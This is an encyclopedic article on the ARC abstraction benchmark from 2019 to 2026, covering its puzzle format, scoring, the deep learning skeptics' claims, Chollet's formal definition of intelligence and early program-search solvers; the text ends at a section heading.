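# The ARC abstraction benchmark as a test of deep learning skepticism, 2019 to 2026

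## The ARC puzzles and how they are scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that test whether a computer program or a person can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the name was changed to avoid confusion with other AI tests called ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains the puzzles, runs yearly contests and publishes the scores of commercial AI models.

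ARC has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are sets of puzzles on colored grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) is a set of small games without instructions.

ARC is part of a long argument about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies nearly all current AI. People find most of the puzzles easy, but neural networks scored close to zero on them for years. Skeptics took this as evidence that such networks cannot handle problems unlike those in their training data. By late 2026, commercial models were solving almost all of the grid puzzles and, under favorable test conditions, all of the games.

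### The format of the grid puzzles

A puzzle, or "task", in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 begins with a few examples, usually three. Each example is a pair of grids, an input and an output, and the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a test input, occasionally two or three, and has to construct the output for each, including its height and width. A grid can be any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. In the 2019 collection, the median grid was nine cells high and ten wide.

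According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the puzzle files store each grid as lists of whole numbers, and the color assigned to each number is arbitrary. People normally see the grids as colored squares, while a language model can receive them as rows of digits.

The puzzle below follows this format but is not from any of the ARC sets. Each digit is a color, and each dot is a background cell, which the files record as 0.

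```
Example 1
input          output
3 3 3 . .      8 8 8 . .
3 3 3 . 8      8 8 8 . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
```

Example 2
input          output
2 . . . .      . . . . .
2 . . 8 .      . . . 2 .
2 . 8 8 8      . . 2 2 2
. . . . .      . . . . .

Example 3
input          output
6 6 6 . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
. . . 4 4      . . . 6 6
. . . 4 4      . . . 6 6

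Test
input          output
. . . . 1
. 5 . . 1          ?
. 5 5 . .
. 5 . . .
```

In Example 1 the block of 3s stays where it is but turns into 8s, and the single 8 disappears. Several rules would do that. Perhaps 3s always become 8s, or the shape on the left takes the color of the shape on the right, or the bigger shape takes the color of the smaller one.

Example 2 has no 3s, and the shape that survives is on the right, so only the size rule is left. But "bigger" could mean taller, wider or made of more cells. The column of 2s that vanishes in Example 2 is taller than the shape that survives, which rules out height. The row of 6s that vanishes in Example 3 is wider than the surviving block, which rules out width. The number of cells fits all three examples, with six against one in Example 1 and four against three in the other two. The rule is therefore to give the shape with more cells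 the color of the smaller shape, and erase the smaller shape.

In the test input the 5s fill four cells and the 1s fill two. The 5s become 1s and the old pair of 1s goes:

```
. . . . .
. 1 . . .
. 1 1 . .
. 1 . . .
```

Neither 5 nor 1 occurs in the examples, so a list of color replacements copied from them would be useless. But a solver could take a different shortcut by ignoring shapes, counting how often each color occurs, and repainting the most common color with the rarest. Because each shape has its own color, this gives the same answer, and nobody could tell from the score which of the two rules the solver had used.

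The answer must match in every cell. A solver that returned the test input above unchanged would get 14 of the 20 cells right and receive no credit. Some teams track the share of correct cells while developing a system, but this doesn't count toward official scores. Chollet originally allowed three attempts for each test input, and the current rule allows two. In announcing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) justified the second attempt by saying that some tasks are ambiguous and take two guesses to settle.

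### Core knowledge

Any puzzle presupposes some knowledge. Chollet wanted to keep that knowledge small, state it openly, and draw it from what people have without schooling, so that neither people nor machines would gain from having learned more facts. He took the list from research in developmental psychology on "core knowledge", the basic ideas that children acquire very early, typically before the age of four. Chollet named four groups:

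- Objects. Cells that touch or share a color form a thing. Things persist when noise or another object covers part of them, and they can affect each other by contact.
- Goals. Some input and output pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles. Chollet thought this idea useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. Solvers need to count, compare and sort, and to do simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
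- Geometry and topology. These include lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, shifting, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

The worked puzzle requires only an understanding of objects and numbers. For the games of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adds basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the recognition that some objects act with intent. The games' designers also banned letters, digits, pictures of recognizable things and conventions like green for "go". It is uncertain how well any of this captures what people are born knowing, as Chollet conceded in 2019, because psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate.

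### Why every task has its own rule

The reasoning behind ARC's design depends on how AI systems learn. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a body of data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of its training, on an enormous amount of text. Test-time compute is the computation a trained system uses to answer a particular question, for instance by writing out intermediate steps or trying many candidate answers.

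A network that has seen enough chess positions can play chess well, but its skill may reflect the volume of practice and be weak evidence of how it would handle a new game. Unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill at any fixed task, as Chollet put it. He wanted a test that nobody could rehearse for, so each ARC task has its own rule. Memorizing the answer to the puzzle above doesn't help with a puzzle about completing a symmetrical pattern, and three examples are far too few for the usual kind of statistical learning.

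People made most of the tasks by hand because, if a single program had generated them all, a developer could have reconstructed that program and used it to solve every task. Chollet also required that developers not know the test tasks, because a developer who knew them could work out the solutions and write them into the software.

Novelty of this kind is a matter of degree. The first version had only 1,000 tasks, and Chollet warned that overlap between them might allow shortcuts. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's reviewers compared the tasks and looked for pairs that a single program could solve. A more serious weakness appeared once models could produce puzzles themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model repeatedly invents tasks in the ARC style, solves them, checks the solutions, and trains on its own successful reasoning. Millions of such tasks could cover the likely rules so densely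 that a hidden task, though strictly new, closely resembles something from training. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. Keeping tasks private therefore does more to prevent memorized answers than to prevent heavy practice.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Each version comes in several sets of tasks, which differ in who can see them.

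| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | none | 25 (demonstration) | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so it has to send the tasks there. It requires each company to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges in the ARC Prize testing policy that some leakage is possible over time, which is why the tasks are called "semi-private". The foundation uses the private set to decide the contests, and very few people have access to it.

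The contests take place on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Entrants submit a complete program, which runs without an internet connection and so cannot query a commercial model. In 2025 each submission had about $50 worth of computing. Simon Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry built within that year's ARC-AGI-2 limit of twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors. To fit a freely available language model with 176 billion weights onto this hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. "Public" here refers to the ranking rather than the tasks. Under the rules introduced in 2025, the live ranking uses semi-private tasks and the final ranking uses the private set.

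Commercial models are tested under different conditions. On the grid puzzles, the model receives a task and returns a grid, by default without web search or the ability to run code. ARC Prize's policy allows up to $10,000 per run, or about $83 for each of 120 tasks, compared with roughly 42 cents per task in the 2025 contest. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded that limit, costing between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

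Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, even for the same system. When the foundation added the semi-private set to ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, it ran several existing systems on both that set and the public evaluation tasks, and the gap between the two scores varied too much for a fixed correction to convert one into the other. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. The language model Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14% and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%, but a system by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

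Part of the explanation is that the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were easier. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also points to a problem with the private set, whose 100 tasks stayed the same through four contests from 2020 to 2024. Entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores on those tasks, each a small hint about what worked. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation matched human accuracy across the evaluation sets to within one percentage point, so differences between scores on those sets are easier to interpret. The foundation has described the public games of ARC-AGI-3 inconsistently. In its technical report it calls them easier than the hidden games, but in its later testing policy it calls them harder than the semi-private games.

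### Scores at launch and in late 2026

In 2019 Chollet knew of no machine learning technique that could make meaningful progress on ARC. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20% on the private set by searching through hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* reports a best early score of 3.0% on the benchmark of the same name, shared by two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, and treats any score under 5% as little more than noise. ARC Prize had used partial results to estimate a score of 4% for an unreleased preview of o3.

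ARC-AGI-3 scores instead measure how few moves a system needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI systems at 0.26%. The foundation then changed the formula to compare systems with a more typical human player instead of the second-best, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The technical report of April 2026 gives a best score of 0.50%.

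The late 2026 figures in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and belong to OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November. The model is one of ten entries on that page from June to November 2026 that tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a "provider adapter". This is a form of harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and it lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with such an adapter and 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

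Offline systems scored only a little lower on the grid puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports this result. The team Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

| Version | Launch | Format | Best score near launch | Best score in late 2026 |
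|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Grid puzzles | 20% (2020 contest, private set) | 98.5% (semi-private set) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 3.0% (semi-private set) | 95.8% (semi-private set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.50% (semi-private set) | 100% (semi-private set, provider adapter) |

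## What deep learning skeptics claimed, and Chollet's definition of intelligence

The skeptics who cited ARC's low scores doubted different things. A skeptic could believe that neural networks fail on unfamiliar problems but still expect larger networks to do better, or could doubt that size would be enough and still not think that machines need explicit rules. Most of the skeptics' arguments are older than ARC and are based on other evidence, including image recognition, video games and small experiments with numbers.

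### The case against deep learning alone

Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, explained his view in two 2017 essays. In *The limitations of deep learning*, he described a network as a chain of simple geometric transformations. An input such as an image becomes a point in a space of numbers, and the layers move that point in turn until it reaches the output. Training adjusts the layers in small steps, which works only if the whole transformation is smooth. Ordinary computer programs, by contrast, are full of abrupt yes-or-no decisions. Chollet concluded that most programs one might want a machine to learn are not smooth in this way, and that adding layers and data would "not solve the more fundamental problem".

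Chollet argued that networks are capable only of "local generalization," meaning that their outputs soon stop making sense when new inputs differ from the training inputs. He contrasted this with people's "extreme generalization," the ability to adapt to situations they have never met with little or no new data. His essay used the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need a dense sample of launches to learn the right settings, while people can work them out from physics.

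Chollet still saw a use for neural networks. In *The future of deep learning*, he proposed combining them with program search. The networks would provide intuition and pattern recognition, and the program-like parts would provide reasoning and memory. The system would keep useful pieces of program in a library and reuse them on later tasks. He gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an early example because it combines neural networks with a hand-coded search through possible moves. He said the same considerations applied to every kind of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

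Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a longer list of complaints in *Deep Learning* (2018). He thanked Chollet for comments and noted that Chollet's textbook made similar points, so the two critiques are not independent. Marcus's main example was an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even ones. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. Adding layers did not help. Marcus called the region around the training examples the "training space" and argued that the far larger networks of 2018 still failed outside theirs. For instance, researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a system trained on the video game Breakout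 failed when they changed the height of the paddle.

Marcus also complained that networks need too much data. In his own experiments, seven-month-old infants had picked up an abstract pattern from two minutes of unlabeled examples, while deep learning worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of them. His remedy, which resembled Chollet's, was to keep deep learning for perception and add systems that manipulate symbols for inference. The symbols in an equation such as *f* = *ma* stand for any number, so the equation gives the right answer even for values that nobody has tried.

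Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with much of the diagnosis. She wrote that no AI system was close to forming humanlike abstractions, such as the one that lets people speak of a bridge across a river, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap. She and Douglas Hofstadter had studied this ability with letter puzzles that, like ARC tasks, give very little evidence for a rule. In one puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must change *ppqqrrss* in the same way. A natural answer is *ppqqrrtt*, which requires treating each pair of letters as a single letter.

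But Mitchell also criticized purely symbolic methods. One well-known program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, finds analogies between two situations after someone has divided each into objects, attributes and relations. Mitchell argued that people divide up the situations and find the analogy at the same time, and that the division depends on the analogy they are considering. ARC tasks have the same difficulty, since what counts as an object in a grid may depend on the rule.

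By 2022 the argument had shifted to language models. Marcus's essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), disputed the idea that more data and larger models would be enough. He later told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay cited research in which larger models stopped improving on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. It also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time so that players cannot memorize it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one.

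Chollet made a similar case in June 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about ARC. In remarks reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he said that language models retrieve and interpolate what they have memorized and cannot adapt to novelty. He made an exception for models that run inside a search loop or use "active inference", his term for learning that continues while the model works on a problem. He was therefore criticizing a particular way of using language models. In August 2024 he told a conference that language models' apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial fixes, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

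### The case for scale

The main evidence for the opposing view came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported "scaling laws" under which language models predict text better with more training data. Marcus's Nautilus essay names two optimists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that computers able to think were only a few years away. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything".

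Hinton's statement was about deep learning as a method and allowed for new designs. Marcus reported in 2018 that Hinton had earlier called himself "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard way of training networks. Patel and Chollet debated the stronger view that existing designs would suffice if they were large enough. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes their conversation as a disagreement about scaling and AGI.

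Two other defenders of deep learning, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, wrote in the magazine Noema in 2022 that self-supervised learning had made an old complaint moot. Critics had said that networks needed too much hand-labeled data, but models such as GPT-3 train on text without labels. This answers only part of Marcus's objection, because he had already said in 2018 that learning without labels would still require enormous amounts of data.

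The optimistic argument also assumes that better word prediction will eventually bring the ability to learn an unfamiliar rule. Kaplan's group measured how well models predict words, and their results do not guarantee that this ability will follow. Marcus thought it would not, and he added that the scaling laws were observed regularities that might stop holding. ARC was a useful test of this question because its designers had tried to make general knowledge of text useless for solving it.

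### Four claims and the ARC results that would test them

The skeptics' writings contain at least four separable claims.

| Claim | Held by | ARC result in favor | ARC result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorization:** neural networks succeed only on problems close to their training data | Chollet, Marcus; Mitchell in a weaker form | Networks do well on familiar kinds of puzzle and fail on new ones | Networks solve puzzles unlike anything in their training data |
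| **Scaling:** larger models and more training data will not by themselves bring the ability to solve new kinds of problem | Chollet, Marcus | Scores stay low as models and training data grow | Scores rise steeply with size and data while methods stay the same |
| **Hybrid:** new kinds of problem require explicit symbols or program search alongside neural networks | Chollet, Marcus | Only systems with symbols or program search score well | A network scores well by writing out its answers directly |
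| **Efficiency:** machines need far more data, computation or trials than people to learn the same skill | Chollet, Marcus | Machines match people only after much more practice or computing | Machines match people with similar resources |

The scaling claim follows from the memorization claim. If networks succeed only on problems close to their training data, more data lets them solve more problems, but they still fail on those unlike anything in the data. The scaling claim could still be true if the memorization claim were false, since networks might handle some new problems and then stop improving with size. The hybrid claim is more likely to be wrong than either because it also specifies what must be added to networks. Refuting it would not show that scale is enough.

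A high score cannot settle the memorization claim, because the hidden tasks may resemble something in the training data. Chollet illustrated this in 2019 with a table that stores past situations and responds to each new one by looking up the most similar. With enough entries, it could master any video game while having almost no power to generalize. He allowed that methods derived from deep learning might be capable of more, but wrote that demonstrating it "cannot be done merely by achieving high skill". This is reasonable, but defenders of the memorization claim could then attribute every success to similar training data, and no result would count against them. The fairest test uses a new kind of puzzle and models whose training ended before the puzzles became public.

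Testing the scaling claim requires comparing models that differ only in size and training data. Commercial developers rarely provide such a comparison, since a new model usually differs from the last in its training methods as well. The skeptics claimed that size and data were not sufficient by themselves. If a model does better because it spends more computation on each question, that is evidence that test-time compute helps, but it does not refute the skeptics' claim. Finding that only large models benefit from a new method would not refute it either, because the skeptics could accept that scale was necessary.

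The hybrid claim has the vaguest boundaries. Chollet and Marcus both counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, and by that standard a language model that writes a program and runs it is probably one too. In 2019 Chollet sketched an ARC solver as a program search engine with a hand-built language for expressing rules, but in earlier essays he had also anticipated systems that learn such parts. A language model that answers without running code is a better test of the claim, though that case is also disputable when the model writes out long reasoning first. In his Nautilus essay, Marcus distinguished having symbols from processing them with operations that work for any value. A language model has symbols, because words are symbols, but one can't tell from a score whether it processes them with such operations.

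A perfect score would not necessarily refute the efficiency claim, since a machine might solve every puzzle but use far more resources than a person. A system might also use little of one resource and a lot of another, such as needing only three examples but an enormous amount of computation to use them. The remaining sections therefore treat data, computation and trials separately where the evidence allows.

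### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's definition of intelligence gives part of the efficiency claim a mathematical form. Chollet argued that high skill can come from built-in knowledge or from heavy practice. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue got its skill from its programmers' knowledge. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play, yet ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start ("priors"), what it learned along the way ("experience") and how much the test differs from the practice ("generalization difficulty").

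He used algorithmic complexity to measure these. The complexity of a string of bits *s*, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given another string, *t*, as input. This length is small if *t* contains most of the information in *s*.

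The solution to a task is itself a program, so it has a complexity too. Chollet compared two programs. The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. The "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. Generalization difficulty, GD, is the part of the solution that the training solution does not supply:

```
GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)
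```

Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long and someone who has the training solution needs 300 more bits to produce it. Then GD is 300/1,000, or 0.3. The paper confusingly describes GD as the fraction that the training solution "explains", but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained.

When the training solution also passes the test, GD is zero. Chollet gave a small example in which it fails. A program has to label points on a line, given two training points, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". A very short program can fit both by labeling only numbers above zero "true". That program fails if the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", but a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. For the same reason, Chollet did not expect choosing the simplest program that fits the examples to work well on ARC.

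This first version of GD ignores help from the developer, who may have built solutions to similar puzzles into the system. The "developer-aware" version therefore also makes the initial system available for free:

```
developer-aware GD = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)
```

If the initial system already contains 250 of the 300 missing bits, only 50 remain and the figure falls to 0.05.

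Priors, P, are the fraction of the solution that the initial system already contains. Experience, E, is the fraction that the system could newly learn from its practice data, added up step by step:

```
P = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution)

E = sum over steps of
    [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data)] / H(solution)
```

The formula for intelligence divides developer-aware GD by P + E for each task. It weights the result by the skill level required, the value placed on the task and the probability that training succeeds, then averages over all the tasks in question. The table shows the calculation for one puzzle and two imaginary systems that both always solve it, with the weights set to 1.

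| | System A | System B, with similar puzzles built in |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Present at the start | 200 bits, P = 0.20 | 450 bits, P = 0.45 |
| Learned from the examples | 500 bits, E = 0.50 | 500 bits, E = 0.50 |
| Supplied by neither | 300 bits, GD = 0.30 | 50 bits, GD = 0.05 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.43 | 0.05 |

System A's intelligence score on this puzzle is about eight times System B's, although both systems give the same correct answer. System B's extra knowledge lowers its score both by raising P and by leaving it less to work out.

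P counts only knowledge relevant to the task. A language model's knowledge of French history would have almost no effect on its P for a grid puzzle, but practice on similar puzzles could raise it a lot. E is higher for systems that learn slowly. If one system absorbs everything useful in ten steps and another needs a hundred, the last ninety steps add to E only for the slower system.

The formula does not include computation. Chollet mentioned the efficient use of computing, time and energy as possible additions, but in 2019 he considered the efficient use of information more relevant to progress in AI. A system that learned from three examples would therefore not be rated less intelligent under the original definition for using a vast amount of computation.

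### What an ARC score leaves out

Nobody can calculate the figures in the table for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that prints a given string. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Yuri Gurevich (2024) pointed out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H, the length of that program. He also found a problem with using ratios, because changing the programming language can add a large constant to H. In his example, a change of language adds a million bits to both numbers in a GD of 1/100, which becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1. Gurevich acknowledged that one could agree on a single language with little knowledge built into it. He accepted that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubted that intelligence reduces to it. He thought the mathematics could inspire Chollet's approach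 but was not its foundation.

ARC only partly captures this definition. An ARC-AGI-1 score is the share of tasks solved, so Systems A and B would receive equal credit. The benchmark limits experience within a task by giving every solver the same few examples, but the score does not account for how many similar puzzles a system practiced on beforehand. Chollet also wrote that such a test should be limited to systems whose built-in knowledge (priors) does not go beyond core knowledge. Language models trained on much of the internet meet that condition poorly. Their scores still measure how well they solve these puzzles, but are much weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

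Other definitions of general intelligence avoid this difficulty because they measure something else. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several of them using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a performance-based definition but not under Chollet's, which concerns how a system acquires its skills.

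Chollet was open about the benchmark's limits. Besides the possible overlap between tasks and the uncertainty about core knowledge, he listed three weaknesses in 2019:

- He had no measurement of how much generalization each task required. He hoped to estimate it from how hard people found the task, and later to compare those estimates with an approximation of GD.
- Nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. The evidence from people was also thin. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, but he had not yet tested a large sample.
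- Scoring each task as simply right or wrong was too coarse. He suggested letting the solver request new test inputs and receive feedback until it could answer reliably, with the score depending on how much feedback it needed.

Chollet also proposed testing game-playing systems on new variants of the games they had trained on and measuring how quickly they learned. Marcus had made a related suggestion in 2018, calling for systems that could apply what they learned in one game to another that looked entirely different. Both proposals are closer to the later ARC-AGI-3 than to the grid puzzles.

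Despite these reservations, Chollet expected that people would be able to program a human-level ARC solver by showing it a handful of demonstrations, and that it could take on a wide range of tasks that normally require human reasoning. He based this partly on the fact that people's results on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at other mental tasks. But that correlation holds among people, and a machine might solve the puzzles in a way that is of no use elsewhere. Chollet called his expectations "highly speculative" and compared them with the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that work on chess would lead to broader mental abilities. Chess programs went on to beat the world champion without acquiring those abilities, and Chollet warned that ARC might also have unintelligent shortcuts.

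## Hand-written program search and the low scores of language models, 2020 to early 2024

In the spring of 2020, Kaggle ran a three-month ARC contest that gave Chollet's worry about unintelligent shortcuts a practical test. The contest had 100 hidden tasks, $20,000 in prizes and 914 teams. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a program that used no machine learning and solved 20.6% of the tasks. Language models that had to write an answer directly did much worse for the next four years.

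### How the winning program worked

Wind used program search, which looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes the method in detail. Wind wrote a library of 42 grid operations, such as cropping a grid, filling the inside of a shape or erasing a color. Many came in several versions, including one eraser for each of the ten colors, which brought the total to 142. Each operation takes one grid and returns one grid, so the search can chain up to four of them.

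The worked puzzle from the first section shows how the search proceeds. Its rule is to give the shape with more cells the color of the smaller shape, and erase the smaller shape. This is awkward for a chain of one-grid operations. Once an operation removes the smaller shape, its color is lost, and a fixed instruction such as "paint everything 8" is right only in Example 1. Wind's program had a way around such problems, because it standardized the colors before searching. Suppose it renames the more common color in each input A and the rarer one B, and changes the outputs to match. Example 2 becomes:

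```
input          output
B . . . .      . . . . .
B . . A .      . . . B .
B . A A A      . . B B B
. . . . .      . . . . .
```

Suppose also that the library has only five operations. The program applies each of them to all the inputs and compares the results with the outputs.

| Operation | Result on the three examples |
|---|---|
| Keep the shape with the most cells | Right shape, wrong color |
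| Keep the shape with the fewest cells | Wrong shape |
| Erase color B | Same grids as keeping the shape with the most cells |
| Paint everything B | Right color, one shape too many |
| Flip left to right | Both shapes in the wrong places |

No single operation works, so the program applies all five again to each stored result. Keeping the shape with the most cells and then painting everything B reproduces all three outputs. The program has been applying the same operations to the test input, so it only needs to change the colors back to get the answer.

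Two of the five operations gave identical grids, and the program stores such duplicates only once. This saves time, but the search never distinguishes the rule about shapes from the shortcut of counting colors.

Often several chains fit the examples. Wind's program ranked them by simplicity and submitted the simplest three, because a short chain is less likely than a long one to fit the examples by accident. If no chain fitted exactly, the program laid stored grids on top of each other, treating the background as transparent and choosing grids that matched the cells still unexplained.

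### Why the search could not go much deeper

A library of *n* operations allows *n*<sup>*k*</sup> chains of length *k*. The table shows the number of chains for 142 operations and the time one puzzle would take at an assumed rate of a million chains per second.

| Length of chain | Possible chains | Time for one puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2,863,288 | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 406,586,896 | 7 minutes |
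| 5 | about 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | about 8.2 trillion | 95 days |

Each step multiplies the work by 142, so a computer ten times as fast could not search one step deeper. Removing duplicates helps, and Wind's program stored at most about ten million grids per task. Operations that combine two grids would add far more work. The 20,164 two-step results alone can form more than 400 million pairs, so Wind combined grids only after the main search was over.

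Bober-Irizar and Banerjee distinguish three ways such a search can fail. The library may be unable to express the rule, the right program may be too long to reach in time, or a wrong program may fit the examples but fail the test. A bigger library can express more rules, but it also lengthens the search and makes it more likely that a wrong program will fit the examples. Mitchell also observed that program search in general becomes more daunting as the language becomes more expressive.

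The choice of operations therefore mattered a great deal, and Wind made it by studying ARC. According to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), he first solved 200 public tasks by hand. His program then solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 40%, about twice its rate on the hidden ones. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* describes the contestants' libraries as tailored to ARC and compares them to the features that engineers once designed by hand for a single dataset. In the terms of Chollet's definition, a person had built in much of the skill from the start. Wind wrote that he didn't feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI", a remark quoted in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023).

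*Graphs, Constraints, and Search* introduced ARGA, a program that first divides each grid into objects and then searches for changes to them. On a set of tasks about manipulating objects, ARGA examined roughly a thousandth as many candidates as Wind's program before finding a solution, and the rules it found were more likely to work on the test input. But in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests on all 800 public tasks, ARGA solved 59 and Wind's program solved 369.

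### Half the hidden tasks, but no single program

Together, the 2020 entries solved many more tasks than any single entry. ARC Prize (2024) found that the teams had between them solved 49% of the hidden tasks, all using some form of brute-force program search. It concluded that a large share of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 carried little information about general intelligence.

The 49% overstates what a search program could have scored. It includes every task that any of several hundred teams ever solved, whereas a real entry has to choose its own three answers. The second-placed program, which evolved chains from 50 hand-written operations by a process modeled on natural selection, scored 19%. Combining it with Wind's program gave about 31%. Entrants could submit three times a day, and *Formal Fields* (2020) describes most entries apart from Wind's as mixtures of whatever had worked.

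Even so, the figure shows that roughly half the hidden tasks had rules that people could anticipate and write as short combinations of operations. Any later system scoring below 50% might have solved only those tasks. ARC was still hard for search. No team solved any of the remaining hidden tasks, while in a New York University study people solved an average of about 84% of 40 tasks sampled from the easier public set.

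Progress after 2020 was slow. Chollet and Lab42, a nonprofit laboratory in Davos, ran two further contests, called ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023. As late as April 2023, the best score on the hidden tasks was the 31% from combining the top two programs of 2020. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which presents a newer symbolic solver, describes 2020 to 2022 as dominated by exhaustive search limited by program length.

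MindsAI raised the record to 34% in 2023 with a language model trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, according to Mitchell's newsletter post *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. In its own paper, *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), MindsAI credits this method with helping to win the 2023 ARCathon. The score was only three percentage points above the 2020 record, but it came from a neural network, a kind of system that skeptics had expected to fail.

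Other researchers used neural networks to guide a symbolic search, the kind of combination Chollet had proposed in 2017. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system that writes programs and trains a network to predict which operations a new task will need. With two minutes of computing per task, the network nearly doubled the number of easier public tasks the system solved. But with an hour per task, the system solved only 88 of the 800 public tasks, far fewer than Wind's unguided program, whose library was better suited to ARC.

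### Language models answering in one pass

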